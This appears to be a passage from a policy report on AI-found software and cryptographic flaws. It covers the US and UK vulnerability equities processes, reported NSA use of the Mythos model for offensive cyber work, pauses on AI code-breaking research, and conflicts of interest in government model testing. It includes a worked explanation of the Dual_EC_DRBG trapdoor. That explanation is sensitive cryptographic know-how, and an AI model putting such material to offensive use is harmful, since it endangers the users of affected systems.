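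The finder also sets a deadline, commonly 90 days, after which they may publish the details even if there is no patch. Without a deadline, a maintainer could ignore the report and leave users exposed. When Anthropic withheld details of Mythos Preview's findings in April 2026, it promised to release them within 135 days of reporting each flaw.

Fixing these weaknesses depends on someone having time to write the patches. A large company can assign a team, but many important open-source programs rely on a few volunteers. For that reason, Anthropic's Project Glasswing included $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

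A government agency can pass a report to a software's maintainers when the finder can't reach them or doesn't want to deal with them. Britain's NCSC takes such reports through HackerOne, a company that runs reporting schemes. Because the NCSC is part of GCHQ, a finder might fear that GCHQ would keep the flaw secret. Townsend, a journalist at SecurityWeek, quotes the NCSC's assurance that anything reported to it "is exempt from the equities process and will be disclosed".

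### The American equities process

The White House published the charter of its Vulnerabilities Equities Process on 15 November 2017. The process covers newly discovered flaws that are not publicly known. A flaw counts as publicly known once the vendor is aware of it, so a company that reports a flaw to the vendor first in effect takes the decision about disclosure away from the government.

Ten bodies sit on the Equities Review Board, which makes the decisions:

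- the departments of Commerce, Defense (now War), Energy, Homeland Security, Justice, State and the Treasury
- the Office of Management and Budget
- the Office of the Director of National Intelligence
- the CIA.

The NSA takes part through the Defense Department, with representatives from both its intelligence and defensive sides. It also runs the secretariat, which receives each reported flaw and circulates it to the other participants.

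An agency that finds a flaw submits it with a recommendation to disclose it or keep it secret. The secretariat has one business day to notify the other members. Members with an interest in the flaw then have five business days to agree or object. If one objects, the agencies have seven more business days to settle the dispute before it goes to the board, which meets monthly and votes if it can't reach a consensus. An agency that loses can appeal to the National Security Council.

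If the government decides to disclose a flaw, it tries to tell the vendor within seven business days. Each year, the board reconsiders any flaws the government has kept secret.

The default is to disclose unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw for intelligence, law enforcement or national security. The charter divides the criteria into four groups:

- Defence covers how widely people use the product, how much harm an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and whether enough users would install a patch.
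- Intelligence and law enforcement covers how useful the flaw is, whether there are other ways to get the same information, and whether disclosure would expose the agency's methods.
- Commerce covers the damage to relations with industry if it emerged that the government had known about the flaw.
- International partnerships covers the same risk with other countries.

There is no formula for weighing the criteria against each other. A board could apply them honestly and still keep secret a flaw that most security experts would want fixed.

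### The British equities process

Britain published its procedure a year and two weeks after the American one (SecurityWeek, *UK Spy Agency Joins NSA in Sharing Zero-Day Disclosure Process*). In the announcement, GCHQ and the NCSC (2018) acknowledged that they don't disclose every flaw they find. Cases go to a technical panel of experts from the intelligence agencies, then to an Equity Board that includes other departments "as required". The board's chair is usually a senior NCSC official and answers to the NCSC's chief executive, according to the 2019 annual report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who oversees the agencies' use of their surveillance powers.

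GCHQ asks three main questions when deciding whether to keep a flaw secret: whether anyone can fix it, how much it is needed for intelligence work, and how much danger it poses to Britain and its allies. *The Equities Process*, from the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office, gives terrorism and child sexual exploitation as examples of cases where a secret flaw might help investigators.

| | United States | Britain |
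|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Board of ten departments and agencies | Technical panel, Equity Board and the NCSC's chief executive |
| Who runs it | NSA secretariat | GCHQ, usually with an NCSC official in the chair |
| Default | Disclose | Disclose |
| Reason to keep a flaw | Overriding intelligence, law enforcement or national security interest | Overriding intelligence case, or disclosure would make users less safe |
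| Review of kept flaws | Every year | Within 12 months |
| Main exceptions | Partner agreements and sensitive operations | Flaws reported to the NCSC, which discloses them; flaws that partner agencies have already assessed and shared |

The second British reason for keeping a flaw secret, an unusual one, is that disclosure can make users less safe if few of them will install the patch, because attackers can study the patch to learn about the flaw. ITPro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats from global community* attributes this argument to Ian Levy, then the NCSC's technical director. AI has made studying patches faster and cheaper, so agencies will probably use the argument more often. It is fair for an old industrial controller that nobody can update, but poor for a web browser that updates itself overnight.

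*The UK government publishes a vulnerability equities process*, by the industry group Cybersecurity Tech Accord, criticised the British system because nearly all its decision-makers come from the intelligence agencies. The group welcomed the publication of the process but wanted Britain to name the other departments involved. The American board is broader, with seats for the Treasury, State, Energy and Commerce departments.

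Levy called the demand that every flaw be disclosed "naïve". He argued in Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Reveals Why Some Flaws Are Kept Secret* that if the NCSC left GCHQ, the spies would keep looking for flaws and the defenders would lose their say in how those flaws were handled. That is a good argument for giving defenders a say in these decisions, but not for giving intelligence agencies most of the seats on the bodies that make them.

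### Flaws found under a confidentiality agreement

The US charter has an exception for flaws when "partner agreements" or sensitive operations restrict what the government can do with them. An agency that holds such a flaw keeps its own record of it and reports it to the board's chair. The other members learn only how many of these flaws each agency has. A classified annex defines what the exception covers.

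A flaw learned under a confidentiality agreement with a company can therefore fall outside the normal process, but it's unclear from the public text whether all such flaws do. That depends on whether an AI company counts as a partner under the annex and on how its agreement is worded. A similar problem arose in 2016, before the charter, when the FBI paid an outside party to unlock a terrorist's iPhone. The FBI said it couldn't submit the flaw for review because it had bought the use of the method without the technical details.

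Model testing makes the exception more important. Under the White House's executive order of June 2026, the government's access to a covered frontier model comes with "nondisclosure requirements". These presumably protect the AI company's secrets, such as how the model works, but a broadly worded agreement could cover everything the model produces during the test, including flaws it finds in a third party's software. The agency would then have a reason not to submit those flaws to the board, even if the AI company would be happy to see them fixed.

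The agreement could easily prevent this by stating that the confidentiality terms don't apply to flaws in other people's software, and that either side may report those flaws to the maintainers. The agreements are not public, so outsiders don't know whether any contain such a clause.

### One flaw, three finders

Suppose a new model finds a previously unknown flaw in a free program that millions of servers use to unpack compressed files. An attacker can take over any of these servers by sending it a specially made file.

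If the AI company's own staff run the model, the equities process doesn't apply, because it binds only the government. The company checks that the flaw is real and tells the maintainers, who write a patch. The main risk is delay, because the maintainers may have hundreds of other reports, and an attacker with a similar model may find the flaw before it is patched.

A civilian tester would probably want the same outcome. AISI is not an intelligence agency, so it can report a flaw directly to the maintainers or through the NCSC, which has promised to disclose anything reported to it. It is less clear what would happen if NCSC staff helping with the test found the flaw themselves, because the promise covers reports from others.

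CAISI, the American civilian tester, is part of the Commerce Department, so the charter covers it. If CAISI found a flaw while testing a model and immediately told the software's maintainers, the flaw would no longer meet the charter's definition of "not publicly known". If it instead submitted the flaw to the board and recommended disclosure, the NSA or the CIA could object, and the flaw could then end up being used in an intelligence operation.

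If the NSA finds the flaw, its defensive staff have a reason to get it fixed, because American companies and agencies run the program. Its intelligence staff have a reason to keep it secret, because foreign governments run the program too. Unless an exception applies, the agency has to submit the flaw for review, and its own secretariat handles the case. A single disagreement could take 13 business days before the case reached a board that meets once a month.

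By then the government's 30 days with the model could be over, and the trusted partners who get it next are supposed to look for flaws in this kind of software. If the NSA keeps the flaw secret, it is assuming that nobody else who runs the same model will find it. That assumption is much riskier than it was when the finder was one unusually talented analyst, but it could still hold because models don't find the same flaws each time.

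Whether a flaw stays secret also depends on where the NSA runs the model. If it uses the AI company's own service, the company's staff may see the flaw in their records and report it. If it runs the model on government machines, only the agency would know about the flaw.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

When Anthropic announced Project Glasswing in April, Mythos Preview had found thousands of flaws, but fewer than 1% had been patched. This was partly because the findings were recent, but checking them was also slow. Anthropic has people validate the reports before it passes them on, and they had reviewed only 198 in detail.

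Fixes have since picked up, but the large patch counts that the NCSC's chief executive cited in November include flaws found without AI, so they don't show what share of Glasswing's findings maintainers have repaired. The British government's trials on its own code suggest that repair is fastest when the organisation that finds a flaw also owns the software.

The equities process has a similar capacity problem. In the 2023 fiscal year, the first for which the US government published a figure, it disclosed 39 flaws through the process. It hasn't published the number it kept. If a model found 5,000 flaws for the NSA, the board would have 50 disputes to settle even if the agencies agreed about 99% of the flaws. The board could decide cases in groups, for example by disclosing all flaws in certain kinds of product, but it would then give each flaw less thought.

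AI also changes how much a secret flaw is worth. If an agency can find another way into a target for a few thousand dollars, it loses little by disclosing the flaw it already has, at least while flaws are plentiful. If AI-assisted patching eventually makes them scarce, the few that remain will become more valuable to spies, and the board will find it harder to decide whether to disclose them.

The June order tries to deal with the backlog through a clearinghouse. Section 2(d) gave the Treasury secretary 30 days, until 2 July, to form it with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure that chose to take part. The Treasury had to consult the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. The clearinghouse has three jobs:

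- coordinate the search for flaws, so that ten organisations don't scan the same program and send its maintainers the same report
- look for flaws itself and check that reported ones are real
- decide which flaws need fixing first and help distribute the patches.

The clearinghouse is a sensible response to the shortage of people who can check and fix flaws. But the order gave it no budget of its own, and a maintainer who ignores its priorities faces no penalty. On 2 December, five months after the deadline, the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director still said the administration "is building" its wider collaboration with AI companies and infrastructure operators, so at least part of the work seems to have been unfinished.

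The order also has no rule on whether flaws reported through the clearinghouse are exempt from the equities process. If a company reported a flaw there before telling the vendor, the government could, in theory, decide to keep it secret. Companies have some reason to worry about this, because the NSA helps to form the clearinghouse. The United States could copy the NCSC's promise to disclose everything reported to it. The intelligence agencies would lose little, since the company that found the flaw could tell the vendor at any time.

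### Weaknesses in encryption

Coordinated disclosure works when someone can write a patch. In 2026, AI models found a different kind of weakness, in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. It relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve in a reasonable time, so a better method of solving one can weaken thousands of products at once. Fixing this means replacing the encryption everywhere, which takes years.

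Anthropic published its first results of this kind in July. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* described two attacks that its researchers had found with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures. The other improved on earlier attacks against a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing them put nobody at risk. It also kept others from relying on a weak design.

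The next findings did affect cryptography in use. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that from the summer onwards Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were progressing much faster than expected. They had not cracked encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. This worried the NSA, and the Trump administration asked the companies to pause the work. One fear among intelligence officials was that China could steal the research.

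The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a reprint of a Reuters report of 6 December, gives dates for the pauses. Anthropic had been in a "holding pattern" since October, according to one anonymous source, and Google's research had effectively stopped in November. Reuters' sources said OpenAI had paused too, but VandeHei found it unclear whether all the companies had complied.

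Anthropic nevertheless published papers on 30 November about lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind the newest encryption standards. It may have finished the work before the pause, or the pause may cover only some kinds of research. Soghoian (2026) points out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that many people confused these papers with the secret findings. Outside cryptographers judged the papers interesting but no threat to anything in use.

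On 2 December, the NSA publicly told the owners of national security systems, which hold classified information, to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to withstand future quantum computers that could break many current methods. Trump had already signed an order in June to speed up the change. In its press release, quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), the NSA added the AI companies' discoveries as a second reason for haste and warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information in the hope of reading it later.

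Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the NSA's guidance told operators of those systems to find and remove several methods that lack government approval, including some that websites commonly use. The NSA issued a calmer joint statement with CISA and the National Cyber Director the same day. British officials also confirmed that there was an undisclosed discovery but saw no immediate threat.

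Eight large technology companies, including Apple, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, backed the call to change over. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) quotes Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematician who studies cryptography, as calling such a warning from the NSA "quite rare".

A day later, NIST, which sets the civilian standards, said it had assessed the results Anthropic reported and was confident in its post-quantum standards (NIST, 2026). It urged organisations to switch to them faster, starting with high-risk systems. Soghoian noted that NIST's statement seemed to refer to the published lattice papers, so it left open whether the secret findings also threatened the new standards.

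In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that researchers at each company had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses had always existed, were unrelated to the lattice papers and did not affect the post-quantum standards. Both companies had promptly reported them to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They were also bringing forward the change to their own systems, which had been several years away, to the first half of 2027.

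The next day Reuters reported that the NSA was considering much wider rules. People in the AI industry might need a government security clearance for sensitive cryptographic work, and the NSA would get a "first look" at any significant finding. The rules would also make it harder for commercial users to look for weaknesses with AI. The NSA had shown the proposals to companies, but Reuters couldn't establish whether they would be binding, how widely they would apply or which agency would enforce them.

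| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| AI companies found weaknesses in cryptography now in use and told the government | Official statement and companies' statement |
| There is no immediate, widespread threat | Official statement, after consulting the companies |
| The post-quantum standards don't share the weaknesses | Companies' statement |
| The companies have restricted access to the findings | Companies' statement |
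| Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused research at the NSA's request | Anonymous sources, with some disagreement about who complied |
| The NSA wants clearances and a first look at findings | Two anonymous sources cited by Reuters |

Soghoian writes that the NSA has already "shut down" the companies' research, but Reuters reports only that the companies paused it at the agency's request. In their statement, the companies don't mention a pause, and they defend testing models' cryptographic abilities as good practice. The closest to on-the-record confirmation is a podcast remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that it was up to the government to decide how such work is done and "who sees what when".

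### Should the research slow down?

The case for restriction is stronger for a way to break common encryption than for an ordinary software flaw. Publishing an unpatched flaw endangers the software's users until a patch arrives, usually within weeks. An encryption break could endanger nearly everyone for years if published, and nothing can protect messages that an adversary has already copied. Spies can also steal findings from an AI company's files. Pausing the research leaves less to steal while organisations switch to new encryption.

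Altman called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and accepted the government's lead. His view deserves some weight because the restrictions would apply to his own company, OpenAI. But OpenAI has good commercial reasons to stay on friendly terms with the US government, and a large company could meet a clearance rule more easily than a university or a start-up could.

Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer at MIT, accepts careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, argues that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If American researchers stop, others may find the same weaknesses and keep them secret. She also argues that cryptography gets stronger when people try to break it. According to EconoTimes' *Goldwasser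 Urges Faster Post-Quantum Preparation as AI Advances* (2026), she doesn't think the recent findings show that current encryption is failing, and she wants defences that organisations can change quickly.

The timing supports her argument. In July, Willison (2026) quoted the cryptographer Matthew Green's argument that there could hardly be a better moment for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world is choosing and installing new ones. A weakness found now might change a standard before most organisations adopt it, as could happen with HAWK, while the same weakness found in 2030 could force everyone to start again. A long halt would leave the new standards less thoroughly tested just as the NSA is telling people to rely on them.

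Large companies and independent experts quickly objected to the NSA's proposals, insisting that controls on research would harm national security (Geller, 2026, *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*). The headline of Constantin (2026), *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, quotes the view that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". That view has some historical support, because the US government tried in the 1990s to control the use and export of strong encryption and eventually failed. The comparison is inexact because those controls applied to software that anyone could copy, while the new research depends on unreleased models and huge amounts of computing power, which only a few companies have.

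How much a pause would achieve depends on how far behind other developers are. In AISI's July comparison, open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months at hacking. If the gap in mathematics is similar, and other developers are willing to spend as much on computing, a pause might gain less than a year. Anthropic and OpenAI, which have more money and expertise than almost anyone, expect to need until the first half of 2027 to convert their own systems, and a hospital or a water company will take longer.

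Secrecy also hurts those organisations, because none of the official statements names the affected algorithms and security teams have had to rely on hints. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, was briefed on the findings and called the matter urgent. Rob Joyce, a former senior NSA official, thought people were reading too much into the warnings and called the change a strategic priority, not an emergency. Soghoian fears that panic will lead to rushed upgrades that cost more and take important systems offline. He wants independent cryptographers to be briefed and allowed to talk, and NIST to speak for the government instead of the NSA.

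The case for limiting who can see the findings is much stronger than the case for stopping the research. Anthropic and OpenAI have already limited access, which is compatible with Goldwasser's argument for careful disclosure. Stopping the research would protect against theft only until rivals caught up, and it would delay the discovery of problems that defenders need to know about. A short pause to improve security around the models would be reasonable, but an indefinite one would be hard to justify on the public evidence.

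The first-look proposal raises the same problem as the confidentiality agreements. A weakness in common encryption is valuable to both the NSA's defenders and its codebreakers. Under the 2017 charter, government staff who find a flaw in a cryptographic function that the NSA has certified or approved must report it to the NSA, which must then submit it to the equities process. Extending that duty to findings from AI companies would be a safeguard. But if the companies had to report their findings under secrecy rules, the NSA might be able to treat those findings as covered by a partner agreement and withhold them from the rest of the board.

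The NSA and NIST could receive each finding at the same time, before the people who maintain the affected systems. After a fixed number of days, the company could brief those people unless the full Equities Review Board objected. This would give the NSA time to protect classified networks without letting it keep a finding secret by itself.

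## Can an agency that hacks also be a fair judge of hacking tools?

General Joshua Rudd runs both the NSA, which breaks into foreign networks to gather intelligence, and US Cyber Command, which carries out military cyberattacks. Under Executive Order 14409, he also decides how good at hacking a model must be to count as a covered frontier model. His staff may want to use a model they have tested, keep the flaws it finds secret, or stop a rival from getting it. Any of these interests could affect what the government does after a test, but not all of them would make the test itself unfair.

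### Where bias could get into a test

The result of a single run on a cyber range is hard to skew, because the model either takes control of the network or fails to. Testers have much more freedom before the run, when they choose the tasks and decide how much time and money the model gets, and after it, when someone sets a threshold and writes a report.

An agency that wants to use a model will probably test it thoroughly, since its staff want to know the most it can do. Its interest in using the model is more likely to bias the threshold for covering a model. The government can get a covered model up to 30 days before the trusted partners, so officials who want early access to many models have a reason to set the threshold low. But they may also want to set it high, because parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 in June under export controls, and officials who lost a useful tool that way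 may hesitate to call the next one dangerous. Outsiders don't know the threshold, so they can't tell which pressure is stronger.

An agency's desire to keep a flaw secret mostly matters after the test, when officials use the equities process to decide whether to disclose it. But it could also distort the report. If a model got into a network through a flaw that the NSA wanted to keep secret, staff might leave that success out of what they told the company or other agencies, making the model look weaker than it was.

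An agency that wants to keep a model from rivals has a reason to exaggerate the model's abilities, because a frightening result helps justify restrictions. No public evidence shows that the NSA has done this. In the clearest case of an American delay, the Office of the National Cyber Director reportedly asked companies in September to withhold new models from AISI. The request concerned which country tested first and didn't depend on any test result.

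### What the NSA has reportedly done with Mythos

Most of what is known about the NSA's own use of frontier models comes from anonymous sources. Senator Mark Warner is one of the few people to speak on the record. He told Politico that Rudd had briefed him and Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, on Mythos (Government Executive, 2026).

The NSA began with its own systems and then looked for vulnerabilities in Microsoft's, according to *Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* (Curry, 2026). Governments everywhere use Microsoft software, so both the NSA's defenders and its hackers would want to know about a flaw in it.

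In early June, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had placed about six engineers at the NSA to help staff use Mythos and adapt it for specialised work. The newspaper relied on two people familiar with the arrangement, who expected the model to be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China or Iran (Paganini, 2026, *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos*).

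Other outlets described the same report differently. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* opens by saying that the NSA "is using" the model for offensive operations. The headline of TechCrunch's *NSA said to be readying Anthropic’s Mythos for use in cyber operations* (2026) suggests the agency was preparing to use it, and Curry writes that the agency had begun exploring offensive use. An NSA spokesperson would neither confirm nor deny the story to TechCrunch. Paganini and The Decoder both say it was unclear whether the engineers had any part in live operations.

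The fullest account is a New York Times article from August, which The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted as *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026). Unnamed officials told the Times that the NSA was using versions of Mythos on an "experimental" basis to test the US military's defences and to look for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. Current and former officials also described tests of whether the model could hack into highly protected foreign networks.

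Even this leaves open the main question of how staff would look for weaknesses in a foreign network. They could study copies of its software in a laboratory, or they could send the model into the network itself, which would be a live operation whatever officials called it. The word "experimental" fits laboratory work better but doesn't rule out a live operation.

The terms of access are also unclear. An unnamed official cited by DiMolfetta said that the NSA's red teams, which attack its own side's systems to test their security, were allowed to use Mythos through Project Glasswing. That programme lets organisations look for flaws in systems they are responsible for, which would not cover a Chinese government network. If the reports of offensive work are right, the NSA presumably had a separate agreement with Anthropic. One of DiMolfetta's sources did mention "prior arrangements" that might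 let the agency keep using earlier versions after it lost Mythos 5.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The NSA wants access to all the models | Its deputy director, on the record |
| Rudd briefed senior senators on Mythos | Warner, on the record |
| The NSA uses Mythos | Anonymous sources in several outlets; the agency won't confirm it |
| US agencies have used Mythos to test American systems | Warner, on the record, and anonymous officials |
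| About six Anthropic engineers work at the NSA | Two anonymous sources cited by the Financial Times |
| The NSA looks for weaknesses in foreign networks with Mythos | Anonymous current and former officials |
| The NSA has used Mythos in live operations | Not established; reports differ |

Military officials have been more open about their interest in attack. Paul Lyons, a senior cyber policy official at the Pentagon, called frontier models such as Mythos a "watershed moment" in a speech that also covered the importance of cyber offence, according to CyberScoop. Cyber Command is building systems that let its operators switch between models from any supplier. Its chief AI officer, Brigadier General Reid Novotny, said the systems should work even with an open-source Chinese model, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026).

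This shows that the NSA badly wants the tools it judges, but not that it has skewed a test. A former senior official told the New York Times that giving up Mythos would have been "unilateral disarmament".

The engineers' help could make comparisons between models unfair even if everyone is honest, because staff who have had months of help with one company's model will probably get more out of it than out of a competitor's. Anthropic could also learn something about how the NSA tests models. There is no evidence that the engineers have worked on the classified benchmark, and a rule keeping them away from it would remove most of the concern.

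### Dual_EC_DRBG

The NSA has previously judged technology that it also wanted to break. In 2006 NIST published a standard containing four methods for generating random numbers, which computers use to make encryption keys. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA.

The method uses two published points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a kind of curve whose points can be added together under special rules. The computer keeps a secret number, t. It multiplies Q by t and outputs most of one coordinate of the result as its random number. It then multiplies P by t and uses one coordinate of the result as its next secret number. Working back from the output to t should be practically impossible.

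But whoever chose the points could have picked P so that P = dQ, and kept the number d. Given an output, that person could recover the point tQ by trying the 65,536 possibilities for the 16 missing bits. Multiplying it by d gives d(tQ) = t(dQ) = tP, which contains the computer's next secret number. They could then predict everything the generator produced from that point on, including encryption keys.

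In 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out that Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating random numbers in a NIST standard, could contain a trapdoor. Anyone with a certain secret number could predict the method's output, but the researchers couldn't tell whether anyone had that number. In 2013 newspapers reported, from documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that the NSA had deliberately weakened the standard. NIST advised people to stop using the method and later removed it. The NSA has never admitted to having the secret number, though its research director wrote in 2015 that it should have stopped supporting the method as soon as researchers found that a trapdoor was possible.

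If the reports are right, the NSA's interest in spying corrupted a technical judgement that other people relied on, which makes this case the most worrying precedent for a benchmark. Outsiders found the problem only because the standard, unlike the benchmark, was public.

An older case is more favourable to the agency. In the 1970s the NSA advised on DES, a cipher that became the American civilian standard, and critics suspected that it had hidden a weakness in the cipher's internal tables. Around 1990 academics discovered a powerful method of attack and found that the tables had been built to resist it. However, the NSA had also persuaded the designers to accept a short key, which left the cipher open to anyone with enough computing power. In 1998 campaigners built a machine that found a key in under three days.

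### EternalBlue and the Windows flaw of 2020

EternalBlue was an exploit for a flaw in how Windows computers share files. Former NSA employees told the Washington Post that the agency had used it for more than five years. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, reportedly after the NSA warned it about the flaw. A month later, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit. In May, the WannaCry ransomware used it to spread to more than 200,000 computers and disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England.

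The NSA seems to have judged EternalBlue's power correctly, which was why it kept the exploit. The harm came because the agency kept the flaw secret and failed to protect the exploit from thieves. Even a fair test of an AI model could lead to similar harm if the agency then kept secret a flaw the model had found, or let a copy of the model be stolen.

In January 2020 the NSA took the opposite course and told Microsoft about a flaw it had found, which let an attacker forge the digital signature Windows uses to check who made a program. The flaw would have been very useful to a spy, because a forged signature could make malicious software look as if it came from a trusted company. Microsoft patched the flaw and publicly credited the NSA, which the agency had not previously allowed.

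That disclosure is evidence that the NSA's defensive staff can persuade the agency to report a flaw instead of keeping it for hacking. But the agency chose to publicise this case, and outsiders can't see how many similar flaws it kept secret.

### Splitting the NSA, then merging it

After the Snowden leaks, President Obama appointed five outside experts to review American surveillance. In December 2013 they advised him to move the NSA's defensive arm, then called the Information Assurance Directorate, into a separate agency within the Pentagon. They also wanted different people to lead the NSA and Cyber Command. Obama kept a single leader for both, and the defensive arm stayed in the NSA.

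In February 2016, however, the agency announced a reorganisation called NSA21, which Hackett (2016) had reported a few days earlier in *NSA Plans Controversial Restructure*. *The NSA is merging its cyber offense and defense teams*, a Verge article, explains that people who collected vulnerabilities for espionage would work alongside those who collected them to protect American networks. In October 2019 the NSA created a new Cybersecurity Directorate, partly with staff from the merged operations directorate, to bring its foreign intelligence and defensive work closer together.

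The timing suggests that these structures don't explain the NSA's conduct well. The agency promoted Dual_EC_DRBG and was using EternalBlue while its defenders still had their own directorate. It disclosed the Windows flaw three months after the defenders got a new one. A separate office inside the NSA evidently wasn't enough to prevent the earlier failures, and the United States has never tried the full separation that the experts proposed.

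Rudd is now reorganising the agency again, with new centres planned for AI, China and cyber, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA plans major reorganization with new AI, China and cyber centers*. If the AI centre both supplies models to the NSA's hackers and maintains the benchmark, the conflict of interest will be within a single office.

### The case for a combined agency

People who break into networks know which abilities matter and can tell whether an attack that looks minor in a test would be devastating in practice. A tester without that experience may measure what is easy to measure. Rudd took the job without direct experience in cyberspace, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CYBERCOM Nominee Cautions Against Creating Cyber Force, Splitting Off NSA* (2026), so he will depend heavily on people who have it.

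There are also few people with these skills, and governments struggle to match what AI companies pay them. Two agencies would have to compete for the same staff and build some of the same tools. Their work would also overlap, because the skill used to find flaws in a government's own systems also finds them in an adversary's. Senior NSA officials argued that it would be far harder to find and patch flaws in the Pentagon's systems without Mythos, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

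A cyber defense agency that is separate from the intelligence agencies may also get less access to models. Mitchell reported that in April the NSA was already using Mythos Preview while CISA had no access to it. But the administration had spent a year shrinking CISA, which is at least as likely an explanation as its separation. The Commerce Department's testers, who are also civilians, were reportedly testing the model by April.

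Politicians who defend combined leadership mostly mean joint leadership of the NSA and Cyber Command. Representative Don Bacon told The Record that separating the two would "create dysfunction", and Senator Mike Rounds said that joint leadership allowed timely decisions. Rudd, in *GEN Rudd Witness Statement*, praised the "powerful combination" of the NSA's intelligence and Cyber Command's operations. These are good reasons for spies and military hackers to work closely together, but they have little to do with whether either should judge a company's product.

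### The case for separation

The main argument for separating testing from hacking is trust. An AI company that submits an unreleased model with its safeguards off wants the government to test it and then give it back. Unlike a civilian tester, the NSA has a use for such a model after the test, so the company has to rely on the agency's promise not to keep a copy or use it against foreign networks. Foreign customers may also wonder what an American company has agreed to.

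People who find security flaws also have to decide whether to trust an agency that hacks before they report a flaw to it. Britain's NCSC promises to disclose whatever it receives. France's ANSSI has no spying role, and since 2016 French law has let it keep secret the identity of anyone who reports a flaw in good faith. The French arrangement is easier to trust because finders don't have to rely on a spy agency's account of its own secret decisions.

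Separation can be incomplete. In Germany, the Interior Ministry oversees both the BSI and ZITiS, an office that has developed surveillance and decryption tools for the security services since 2017. A minister responsible for both could still pressure the BSI over a flaw that the security services could use.

Neither country can yet show that separation improves tests of AI models, because ANSSI has published none and the BSI only recently became responsible for them. Britain, which combines a civilian institute with advisers from GCHQ's defensive arm, has the best record. But AISI is less separate from GCHQ in practice than it is formally. Mitchell reported in April that the NSA's British counterparts had said they had access to Mythos Preview through AISI, so a company that shares a model with AISI should ask who else in the British government can use it, and for what.

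### Who should lead the testing?

The clear advantage of putting the NSA in charge is that the people who know the most about attacks would make the decision. It also makes sense for the hardest classified tests, which nobody else could build. But the NSA could get every model on the first day of the review while someone else set the threshold, so the usual argument for its role, that intelligence agencies need early access to dangerous models, isn't a reason to let it decide.

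Until June, the United States put a civilian body in charge, with the NSA as an adviser. That arrangement is easier to trust, but the history of Dual_EC_DRBG shows how it can fail. NIST was formally responsible for that standard and had to consult the NSA, and it accepted a method the NSA had supplied. In 2014, a committee of outside advisers told NIST that it could take the NSA's advice but needed enough experts of its own to judge that advice and, if necessary, reject it. CAISI needs its own experts too, because if it could not understand or check the NSA's classified scores, it would have to accept them and would be only formally in charge.

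A civilian body isn't necessarily neutral either. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, whose job includes promoting American business, and CAISI's leaders could face pressure to go easy on an American company before an important launch. The NSA has no duty to promote business, so it may be more willing to deliver bad news.

Separating their duties would make better use of the NSA and CAISI. The NSA would build and run the classified tests, CAISI would run its own unclassified ones, and a senior official outside the Department of War would review both sets of results before deciding whether the model was covered.

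Suppose a model fails to take over a protected network alone but succeeds when an NSA operator gives it a hint based on a secret technique. If the NSA leads, its director can decide privately whether the result counts. If CAISI leads and its staff can't see the technique, they may never learn how close the model came. If the two agencies had separate duties, the NSA would have to report both the success and the help the model had, and CAISI could check whether a hint from an ordinary expert also worked. If it did, criminals could probably do the same, and the model should count as covered. If only the secret hint worked, the danger would come mainly from well-funded states.

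This would take time, which is scarce in a 30-day review, and the two bodies would sometimes disagree. Disagreement would be useful if both had to give written reasons, because a large gap between their scores would be the first sign that one of the tests was wrong or biased.

The NSA could reduce the conflict without a new order. It could bar anyone who works on the benchmark from choosing models for operations, and forbid operational use of a model during the government's 30 days unless the company agreed. To check compliance, an inspector could read the access logs that White House officials have reportedly promised companies.

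## Can a government hold back a model after testing it?

Executive Order 14409 gives the US government up to 30 days with a covered frontier model but no new power to block its release, and it disclaims any licensing requirement. Section 5 still preserves all the powers agencies already have under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used one of those powers, and Anthropic withdrew two models.

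### What existing law allows

Just Security argues that the administration would have needed a statute to set up a general licensing system, and that courts would quickly have blocked an attempt to do so by executive order alone. Without such a statute, the government has to rely on laws that Congress wrote for other purposes.

Export control law has been the most useful so far. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends sensitive technology abroad. Giving the technology to a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export. The department can impose the requirement on a single company immediately by sending it a private "is informed" letter. It has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export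 Controls Directive"*.

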